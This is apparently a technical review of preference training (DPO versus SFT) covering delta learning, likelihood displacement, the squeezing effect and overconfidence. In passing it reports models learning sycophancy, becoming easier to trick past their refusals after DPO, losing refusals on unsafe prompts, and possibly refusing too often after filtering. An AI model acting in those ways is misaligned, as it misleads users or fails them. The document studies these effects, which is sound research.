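A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B's own answers as the chosen ones, so the model was never trained on an answer better than it could write. SFT on these answers lowered its average from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO with these answers preferred over those from the 3-billion-parameter model raised the average to 64.3, while DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but both DPO runs used the same text, so the difference between them came from which answers were preferred.

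Ettinger and colleagues used this idea in developing Olmo 3. They found that more SFT on reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made their own reasoning model worse, but that pairing the same texts with much poorer answers made them useful again. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) also reports that delta learning works for reasoning, including when the chosen answers came from a weak model and did harm as SFT data.

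### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a random vector $x$ with $d$ dimensions, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it lies on. The unit vector $\theta^*$ is perpendicular to that plane. The student and two teachers each have their own vector, and a model's error rate is the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$, divided by 180 degrees. A teacher that is right 70% of the time is 54 degrees off, and one that is right 60% of the time is 72 degrees off.

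The better teacher's label, $y_c$, is always the chosen one, and the worse teacher's label, $y_r$, is always the rejected one. With a simplified preference loss, the step on each input is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. This is zero whenever the teachers agree, and the student's own parameters have cancelled out of it. Averaged over all inputs, the step is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

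where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' vectors. This difference points partly towards $\theta^*$ as long as one teacher is better than the other, however poor both are. The rest of it consists of the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are almost perpendicular to the student's errors and so rarely reinforce them. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs can improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

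The improvement depends on stopping training in time. By the same equations, if all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy in this example peaks at only 80.2%. After that the teachers' errors build up, and with unlimited training its accuracy would fall towards 57%, worse than either teacher. SFT on the better teacher's labels would take the student to 70% and leave it there.

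### Which difference does a pair teach?

Real pairs of answers differ in many ways that most developers don't choose. In their largest experiment, Geng and colleagues assumed that a bigger model's answer is better. They took Tülu 3 8B after its SFT stage and trained it with DPO to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o agreed with their assumption on 80.5% of the pairs. The training raised the model's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised the same SFT model's average to 63.0.

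They then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's results improved as the average difference in rating between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model helped more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one, although this may be partly because Tülu had already seen so much strong demonstration data. Two datasets made Tülu worse. Their chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models, so DPO was training Tülu to avoid answers better than its own.

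A fixed pair of models also differs in habits that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well such a habit predicts which answer is the chosen one. If the two models show the habit in fractions $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their answers, a guess based on the habit alone is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

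Suppose the larger model, which supplies the chosen answers, uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A guess based only on bullet points would then pick the chosen answer 75% of the time, and DPO can widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers by teaching the model to use bullet points. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because they all have the same bias. A model can also learn sycophancy from such data. When the answers come from many models, a model that uses more bullet points sometimes supplies the rejected answer, so the biases partly cancel.

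Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from a preference dataset for OLMo 2 and replaced the answers. The original answers, which came from many models and were ranked by a language model, raised the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2's average on four tests by 4.80 points. Answers from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models also gained less from single-pair data than from the original answers, or their scores fell. Using answers from more models, without a judge to rank them, closed part of the gap for most of the models tested. These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' finding that one well-chosen pair matches a large pool, possibly because the two studies used different models and prompts.

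The assumption that a larger model gives better answers can also fail for a particular judgment. Before DPO, Tülu scored 90.1 on tests of how well it resists attempts to get around its refusals. After training on the best Qwen pair, it scored 74.7, although it still refused plainly harmful requests as often as before. Geng and colleagues suggest that these pairs trained Tülu in the wrong direction because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote the chosen answers, was itself easier to trick (57.6) than the smaller model that wrote the rejected ones (71.1). This can't be the full explanation, because Tülu's score also fell, to 82.0, with a dataset whose chosen answers came from a Llama model that was harder to trick than the model that wrote the rejected ones. It fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data. All these datasets used the same prompts, which may include few cases where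 the right response is to recognize a trick.

### A direction without a stopping point

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues controlled the difference completely. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for answers with an exact number of bold section headings and collected 16,384 training examples. They then trained the same model on these answers, but changed the request to ask for bold sections without specifying a number. Finally, they counted the headings the model wrote for new prompts.

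| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with nine sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with two | 2.9 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

No answer in the three-over-two dataset had more than three headings, but the model trained on it with DPO learned to put almost every word in bold. This is a success if more headings are better, since the model went far beyond its examples. But if three is the right number, the DPO model was off by 78, while the model trained with SFT on three-section answers was off by 1.4.

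Every pair in that dataset is evidence for more headings, so the model never gets evidence that four are too many. The weight $w$ shrinks once the model separates the training answers clearly enough, but it doesn't limit the number of headings, because it depends on the probabilities of those answers and not on how many headings the model now writes for other prompts. The overshoot may be unusually large, because Geng and colleagues chose the training settings on a validation set, and if they selected for the most headings, those settings would exaggerate the effect. SFT doesn't set the number of sections exactly either, since training on answers with nine sections led the model to write almost 25.

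For many judgments, the right level is somewhere in the middle. A doctor's chatbot should express some doubt about an uncertain diagnosis, but not so much that the patient ignores it. If the chosen answer in every pair is the more cautious one, DPO teaches more caution, even if each chosen answer has about the right amount. A developer could add pairs in which the chosen answer has the right amount of caution and the rejected one has too much, so that the two kinds of pair balance near the middle. The heading experiment didn't include such pairs.

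### One-sided pairs in the toy model

The toy model of user corrections shows what happens when all the pairs come from one kind of case. In that model, the log-odds of accepting a correction are $b$ if it is wrong and $b + a$ if it is right, with $a = 2$ at the start. Suppose every pair contains a wrong correction, with a chosen reply that holds firm and a rejected one that gives way. The difference between their log-probabilities is $-b$, so the DPO loss is

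$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(b_0 - b)\big)$$

where $b_0 = -1$ is the starting value. The parameter $a$ doesn't appear, so DPO moves only $b$, as SFT did. The subtraction cancels what the two replies have in common. It can't add any information about right corrections, because neither reply was an answer to one.

DPO also keeps lowering $b$ for longer than SFT does. An SFT step lowers $b$ in proportion to $\sigma(b)$, which approaches zero as holding firm becomes certain. A DPO step lowers it in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(\beta(b - b_0))$, which is $\beta$ times the weight in the formula above.

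| $b$ | Right corrections accepted | SFT gradient | DPO gradient ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.050 |
| −2 | 50% | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| −3 | 27% | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| −4 | 12% | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| −10 | 0.03% | 0.00005 | 0.029 |

With a learning rate of 1, SFT takes about 55 steps to reach $b = -4$ and DPO about 65. To reach $b = -10$, where the model rejects practically every correction, SFT needs about 22,000 steps and DPO about 240. SFT on one-sided data almost stops changing the model by itself, while DPO keeps changing it until the developer ends training. Developers often do stop early, since they tend to train for only an epoch or two at a low learning rate. A larger $\beta$ makes DPO's updates larger at first but causes them to shrink sooner.

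Pairs from both sides fix the problem here, as demonstrations from both sides did. The lack of a stopping point then does much less harm, because the best reply to each correction is at one extreme or the other.

### What each half of the gradient does

In the toy model, the rejected reply sustains DPO's push. The chosen reply contributes $\sigma(b)$ to the push and the rejected one contributes $1 - \sigma(b)$, so the rejected reply's share grows from 73% at $b = -1$ to 98% at $b = -4$. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, looked for similar changes in real models by splitting the DPO gradient into the parts that come from the chosen and rejected replies.

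In one study, researchers trained Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 1.7B with SFT and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They collected the final models' answers to new prompts, then calculated whether a step along each half of the DPO gradient at earlier checkpoints would make those answers more or less probable. One half raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the other lowers the probability of the rejected answer. On Pythia, for prompts similar to the training data, the chosen half contributed most of the movement towards the final answers. For prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half at first moved both models towards their final answers while the rejected half moved them away, and later in training this reversed.

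For part of training, each half moves the model away from where it ends up. To test whether this is a hindrance, Wang and colleagues removed each half during that period. Removing the rejected half early in training leaves a weighted form of SFT on the chosen answers. Removing the chosen half later on means the model only learns what to avoid. Both changes lowered the rate at which GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to those of the SFT model. Wang and colleagues conclude that each half keeps the other from going too far. But they didn't scale up the remaining half, so the models also received a weaker training signal, which could account for some of the drop.

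They then tried shifting the balance gradually from mostly the chosen half to mostly the rejected half. Several such schedules raised Qwen3 1.7B's win rate to between 84% and 88%, compared with 72% for standard DPO, and Llama 3 8B's to between 70% and 78%, compared with 67%. They didn't correct for length, and language-model judges tend to favor longer answers, so the real improvement may be smaller. A model with a higher win rate also isn't necessarily better at deciding when to refuse or give way.

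### Comfort in place of help

The clearest sign that preference training can repair a judgment that imitation left unchanged comes from a benchmark for advice. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) study goal displacement, in which a model offers warmth and reassurance instead of the help the user asked for. For example, if someone has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first, a reply that only says to take time to process the news fails because they need to hear about unemployment benefits. To score a reply, a rater ignores every purely supportive sentence and judges whether the rest still answers the request.

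The benchmark has 230 prompts of four types, depending on whether the user is distressed and whether some hard fact stands in the way of an obvious answer:

- With a hard fact and no distress, the model fails if it encourages an impossible plan. One user is 62 and wants to become an airline pilot, a job with a retirement age of 65.
- With a hard fact and distress, it fails if it comforts the user and leaves out the practical problem.
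- With distress alone, the user wants sympathy, and the model fails in the opposite way if it offers unwanted advice.
- With neither, there is little reason to fail, so these prompts serve as a check.

Ariel and Laban ran the benchmark on three released checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B: the pre-trained model, the model after SFT and the model after DPO. The figures are failure rates.

| Type of prompt | Pre-trained | After SFT | After DPO |
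|---|---|---|---|
| Hard fact, no distress | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Hard fact and distress | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Distress alone (unwanted advice) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Neither | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

When a distressed user had a practical problem, SFT left the failure rate at 52.3%, and DPO cut it by almost three-quarters. Unwanted advice dropped sharply after SFT but did not improve after DPO. That drop is weak evidence of greater empathy, because the pre-trained model often produced incoherent text or failed to reply as a conversation partner at all. For the same reason, the model may have failed in different ways on practical problems before and after SFT, even though the rate was the same.

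DPO seems to have made the model better at recognizing when distressed users needed practical help, but no better at recognizing when they didn't. If DPO had only made the model readier to give practical advice, the model should also have given more advice to people who wanted none. A uniform shift in log-odds large enough to explain the fall from 52.3% to 13.8% in failures to give needed advice would have raised unwanted advice from 31.4% to about 76%. It rose only to 34.3%, which is one more failure among 35 prompts.

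Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored these replies, and they agreed only moderately on how serious a failure was. Ariel and Laban therefore scored 75 of the OLMo 2 replies themselves, mixing all four types of prompt. They counted 24% of the pre-trained model's replies as failures, 32% after SFT and 4% after DPO. These percentages don't estimate the true failure rates, because they had picked the sample so that GPT-4.1 counted about half of each model's replies as failures. The improvement again came at the DPO stage.

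The evidence from other models is less precise. Qwen 2.5 7B's failure rate on prompts from distressed users with a practical problem fell from 46.2% in the pre-trained version to 12.3% in the finished one, but there were no checkpoints in between to show which stage of training was responsible. Llama 3 8B, a finished chat model, still failed on 53.8% of these prompts in the human-scored part of the study, so a full course of training doesn't always fix this failure.

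Even the OLMo 2 checkpoints can't show that comparing answers caused the improvement, because the DPO stage changed the data as well as the loss. According to Geng and colleagues, the developers built OLMo 2's preference data in nearly the same way as Tülu 3's, by having strong models write answers and a language model pick the best. Those chosen answers may have combined sympathy with practical help more often than the SFT demonstrations did, in which case imitating them might have worked too. To find out, someone would have to train the SFT checkpoint further on the chosen answers alone and run the benchmark again.

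## When does preference training lower the probability of the answer it should teach?

OLMo 2 gave better advice after its DPO stage, but DPO can cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less probable even as the gap between them and the rejected answers widens. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

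### Three words in two dimensions

Before a language model writes a token, it reduces the text so far to a list of numbers, the hidden state. Every token has an output vector of the same length, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Suppose there are only two dimensions and three possible answers, with output vectors No = (2, 0), Never = (2, −1) and Yes = (0, 2). A hidden state of about (3.1, 2.1) gives No a probability of 0.80, and Never and Yes 0.10 each.

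The developer prefers No to Never, perhaps because Never overstates the case. If DPO can change only the hidden state, it moves that state along the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected answer's vector, which is (2, 0) − (2, −1) = (0, 1). Each unit of movement leaves the score of No unchanged, lowers the score of Never by 1 and raises the score of Yes by 2.

| Units moved | No | Never | Yes | Log gap between No and Never |
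|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.87 | 4.1 |

The DPO loss depends only on the last column, which improves steadily while probability shifts to Yes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on this pair has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.45, so training isn't about to stop. No and Never have the same large first component, which the subtraction cancels. Only the small difference between them remains, and Yes happens to lie in that direction.

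SFT on No would first move the hidden state along (0.2, −0.1), making No more probable and Yes less probable. It would also make Never more probable, so at this stage SFT wouldn't teach the distinction the developer cares about.

### One prompt and one token

In 2024, Razin and colleagues produced the same effect in real models with almost as little data. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. They trained each model for one epoch to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the probability of the preferred answer before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

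| Model | Preference | Before DPO | Lowest point | Notable gains by words with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | – |
| | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | – |
| | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | – |
| | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two words were opposites, the probability went mainly to variants of the chosen word, such as lowercase "yes". This is benign even for Llama, where the original "Yes" almost disappeared. When the two words had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning gained probability too.

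Displacement does not require limited model capacity, many training examples or tokens, or an SFT stage before DPO, although earlier papers had attributed it to these. It appeared with one prompt and one token, and also in models that had not gone through SFT.

Razin and colleagues explain the drop by the geometry of the three-word example. A token gains most if its output vector points in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. When the chosen and rejected vectors are similar, that difference can point far away from the chosen vector, towards unrelated or opposite words.

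### A similarity score for longer answers

For longer answers, the hidden states at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a score for each pair from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state after the prompt and the tokens so far, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The score is the dot product of the chosen and rejected answers' summed hidden states, minus the dot product of the chosen sum with itself. If the chosen sum is (3, 1), a rejected sum of (3, 2) gives a score of 11 − 10 = 1, and a rejected sum of (1, 3) gives 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score means a more similar pair and, according to the theory, a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The full theory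 gives each dot product between hidden states its own coefficient, but most coefficients were positive in practice, so the score sets them all to one.

To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in higher-ranked subsets and gained probability in the lowest-ranked ones. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted displacement.

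CHES also depends on length. Nearly all dot products between hidden states are positive in current models, so a long rejected answer adds positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version that corrects for the lengths of both answers.

### Training to refuse that made models comply

The same paper shows displacement damaging a model's judgment about when to refuse. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labeled each answer a refusal or a non-refusal. The preference data always ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the two answers when they had the same label. DPO on this data still lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.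 The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

The refusal rate fell because of ties, pairs in which both responses refused or neither did. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, which resemble each other much as "No" and "Never" do. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, as training on the full dataset had. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect.

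They then compared three ways to prevent it:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates the most. These tended to be pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rates fell again.
- Adding an SFT term for the chosen answers prevented the fall, but didn't raise refusals as much as filtering did.
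- Replacing the pairs with answers that a variety of other models had written and people had labelled also prevented displacement.

Every prompt in this experiment was unsafe, and the filtered pairs mostly teach the model to refuse rather than comply. Razin and colleagues didn't test whether it still answered harmless requests that look dangerous. Filtering stopped the model from learning the opposite of its training data, but may have made it refuse too often.

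### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain displacement by how softmax responds when training pushes a token down, rather than by the similarity of the answers. A gradient step of size $\eta$ against a token with probability $\pi_l$ lowers that token's score by $\eta(1 - \pi_l)$ and raises the score of every other token $i$ by $\eta\,\pi_i$, so the most probable of those other tokens get the largest increase.

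The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ for a model with four possible tokens. In the third column the step pushes down D, which was already improbable. In the fourth it pushes down B.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but A's rose by 0.09, so nearly all of A's gain came from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that the rejected token always loses probability and the most probable of the others always gains. The rest tend to lose more when the rejected token was already improbable, as C does here.

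They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with at most 2.8 billion parameters by tracking the probabilities of many kinds of answer during DPO. The chosen answers, the rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences all became less probable. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most probable next token at each position in the chosen answers. Over eight epochs, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. DPO had shifted probability toward tokens that the model already rated as likely. Such tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the shift may explain why some models start to repeat phrases.

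Later work attributes the problem to the rejected half of the gradient. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, reports that the rejected half stays too large even when the model can easily tell the answers apart, because DPO's weight doesn't shrink enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves most sharply. It proposes using an existing optimizer that favors flatter regions of the loss.

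### Do the two explanations agree?

Ren and Sutherland consider their conclusions consistent with those of Razin and colleagues, but squeezing can't explain the three-word example. "No" was already the most probable word, so pushing down "Never" should have made it more probable. If each word's score could move independently, raising the score of "No" by 1 and lowering that of "Never" by 1 would increase the probability of "No" from 0.80 to 0.94. "Yes" gains probability instead only because the words share a hidden state and their output vectors overlap.

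Squeezing matters more in longer answers. Once the chosen and rejected answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different contexts, so DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer's tokens without raising that of the chosen answer's tokens in the same context. The tokens that were already most likely gain probability there, and this change can spread to the chosen answer through shared parameters. Both mechanisms can operate in the same training run.

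The two explanations lead to different advice, however. If the problem is that rejected answers are improbable, a developer should use on-policy pairs, since answers the model wrote itself are usually fairly probable. If the problem is that the two answers are too similar, the developer should look for pairs with a clear contrast. In the refusal experiment, the on-policy pairs caused displacement and the off-policy ones didn't, so using on-policy data doesn't always prevent it.

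Ren and Sutherland tested another way to make rejected answers less improbable: applying SFT to both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This slowed the squeezing. The resulting model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT before DPO, but better after four epochs of DPO. Its win rate rose from 47% to 69% with ChatGPT as judge, and from 47% to 60% with Claude as judge.

Evidence from larger models goes against the simple version of this advice. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write programs. The chosen answers were correct programs by GPT-4o, and the rejected ones were programs that failed at least one test. At every size, the trained model did better when the rejected programs came from smaller models than when they were its own failures. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7%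 of new problems when the rejected programs came from its original version, and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

The smaller models' programs were also less probable under the reference model, which should have made squeezing worse. To isolate the effect of probability, Cai and colleagues sampled eight programs per prompt from the same small model and picked either improbable or probable failures, matched for length and share of tests passed. Using the improbable failures produced better students, by up to 1.3 percentage points.

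They suggest that a student's own failures are often too similar to the correct program to provide a useful contrast. This is closer to the geometric account. But the rejected answer can also be too different. In the three larger students, using meaningless text of the same length as the rejected answer improved little on further SFT on the chosen programs. The study doesn't refute the squeezing effect, because it evaluated students by the problems they solved, and the answers' probabilities during training didn't explain which source of rejected programs worked best. It also trained for only one epoch, compared with eight in Ren and Sutherland's experiments.

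### Holding up the chosen answer

A developer can also change the loss. The most common addition is an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the three-word example, the SFT direction is (0.2, −0.1) at the start, but (0.94, −0.91) once DPO has moved the hidden state one unit and No has fallen to 0.51. The term thus pushes back harder as the chosen answer loses probability. It also moves the hidden state along the first dimension, which separates both No and Never from Yes. Once Yes is rare, the SFT term favors No over Never too and no longer works against DPO.

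Cheng and colleagues used an SFT term when they trained Llama 2 to admit ignorance. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probability of the chosen answers hardly fell in runs with such a term, but that study has no runs without it for comparison.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the rejected answer instead. They multiply its part of the loss by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

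$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - f\,\Delta_l)\big)$$

They proved that a single step then leaves the chosen answer more probable than a DPO step would, if the gradients of the two answers point in broadly the same direction. This was true of 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. Some of those pairs are identical or nearly so. In one, both answers are "Female." In another, the chosen answer differs only in calling Dan "the protagonist" and using "a coke" instead of "coke".

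The drawback is a smaller gap between the answers, so Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. Training seems sensitive to small changes in $f$. With $f = 1.05$, which strengthens the push against rejected answers by only 5%, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

Their results also suggest that displacement often does little harm in ordinary conversation. On chosen answers held out of training, perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives each token) was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with $f = 0.95$, so the small change in the loss prevented most of the displacement. But on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4o scores conversations out of 10, the same setting did no better than DPO. Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with it and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Some other settings beat DPO by up to about 0.2 points, but half of the 16 settings they tried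 didn't beat it on either model.

### Why the loss permits displacement

DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty that should keep the model close to the reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss, so this protection is weaker than it seems.

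The difference matters because an answer's penalty is lowest when its probability falls to about 37% of its probability under the reference model. If $t$ is the ratio of these probabilities, the answer contributes $t \log t$ to the KL divergence, weighted by its reference probability. This term is zero at $t = 1$ and lowest at $t = 1/e$. Probabilities add up to one, so they can't all shrink when the penalty covers every answer, but if it covers just two, both can shrink while others grow. The best solution then cuts both to 37% of their reference probability or less, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. With two answers per prompt, one almost certainly does. The proof concerns ideal solutions, so it shows that the loss allows displacement, but not that every training run will produce it.

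Pipano and colleagues replaced $t \log t$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. Their method, SquaredPO, in effect increases $\beta$ for an answer as its probability falls. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's.

| Epochs | DPO: summaries preferred to the original's | SquaredPO: summaries preferred to the original's |
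|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one epoch of DPO, the chosen answers had already lost probability, but the summaries were no worse than the original model's. The summaries got worse with further training. Of the chosen answers that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. However, the experiment used a $\beta$ of 0.01, which restrains DPO only weakly, and SquaredPO barely improved on the original model. The safest conclusion is that an early drop in the probability of chosen answers is a sign that longer training could do harm, and that a developer who stops after one epoch may avoid most of it.

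Changing the loss may not improve general quality enough to justify the effort. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants reliably beat the original. The refusal experiment shows that a model's judgment can still get worse even when its overall quality does not.

### Pairs that differ by a fine distinction

Similar answers are the most prone to displacement, and a model may also need them to learn a calibrated judgment. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a model on answers that differ only in degree and then measured errors in both directions.

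Suppose a developer wants a medical chatbot to call a diagnosis probable when the evidence is not conclusive. The cleanest training pair would be two nearly identical replies, with "probably" in the chosen one and "certainly" in the rejected one. If the replies also differed in length, tone and detail, the model would learn those differences too. But when the replies have more in common, the push against the rejected reply cancels more of the push for the chosen one. Training could then shift probability to a third reply, such as one that declines to discuss the diagnosis.

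Filtering by CHES might remove exactly these pairs, whose small differences are what the model should learn. Filtering did little harm in the refusal experiment because the model didn't need to learn the difference between two refusals. An SFT term seems more suitable here because it keeps the pairs and trains the model directly on the chosen answers, though nobody has tested either method on such distinctions.

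Some developers already train almost entirely on pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a recent family of open models, describes 245,898 preference pairs whose answers a judge scored from 1 to 5. In 97.9% of the pairs, the two scores differ by at least two points. Training on these pairs should be fairly safe from displacement, but few of them pair a good answer with a slightly worse one.

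DPO does seem to work poorly on close pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and got worse results as the gap between the two answers' ratings narrowed. They then ran DPO on the wider pairs and SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the resulting model had a length-corrected win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs. It did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 3.8% when they applied SFT to about half the data, so the gain also depended on limiting SFT to the closest pairs.

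This method can learn from the good answer but not from how it differs from the slightly worse one, because SFT never shows the model the worse answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tries to use that difference. It treats similar pairs as too noisy for DPO's loss but still useful for finding small changes to the model that raise the chosen answer's probability and lower the rejected one's.

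The risk may be narrower than the inference suggests. Ratings measure quality, while CHES measures how similarly the model represents two answers, and two equally good answers can have little in common. Similar wording doesn't guarantee displacement either. When Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by the number of edits between the answers, the chosen answers usually gained probability, even in the subsets with the most similar wording. Pairing "probably" with "certainly" might therefore be safe if the model represents them differently enough.

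Many judgments can also be taught with pairs of clearly different answers. To learn when to refuse, a model must distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it, but the two answers in each pair can be a refusal and a helpful reply. The danger is greater for judgments of degree, such as how much to hedge or how strongly to warn, because the two answers may be very similar.

Even when the chosen and rejected answers clearly differ, two-sided data can cause some displacement. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that a chosen answer loses more probability when it is also the rejected answer for other prompts. A balanced refusal dataset has this property because refusals are chosen for harmful prompts and rejected for harmless look-alikes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that equal progress on the preference loss can hide very different shifts in probability, so a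 developer needs to track the probability of the chosen answers and read what the model writes.

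## Does preference optimization make models overconfident?

In the experiments on refusals and user corrections, imitation often did more harm than training on comparisons. For numerical confidence, training on comparisons usually does more harm, because SFT, unlike DPO, trains a model to match the frequencies in its data.

### What each loss rewards

Suppose a model can't tell apart the yes-or-no questions in some group, and "yes" is the right answer to 70% of them. Under SFT on the right answers, the average loss is 0.61 when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, 0.76 at 0.9, and 1.39 at 0.99. The loss is lowest at 0.7, so the best-fitting model is calibrated.

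Now suppose a developer turns the same questions into preference pairs, with the right answer chosen and the wrong one rejected. "Yes" is the chosen answer in 70% of the pairs, and the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

where $p$ is the trained model's probability of "yes" and $p_0$ is the reference model's. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model is undecided, $p$ is 0.7, as under SFT. But developers usually set $\beta$ much lower. At 0.05, the last term is 16.9 and $p$ is above 0.9999999, so the model is practically certain of an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. Real training normally stops long before this point, but it moves in this direction. If all the pairs favor "yes", the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the ratio grows. The loss also measures only changes from the reference model, so it does nothing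 to correct a reference model that is already overconfident.

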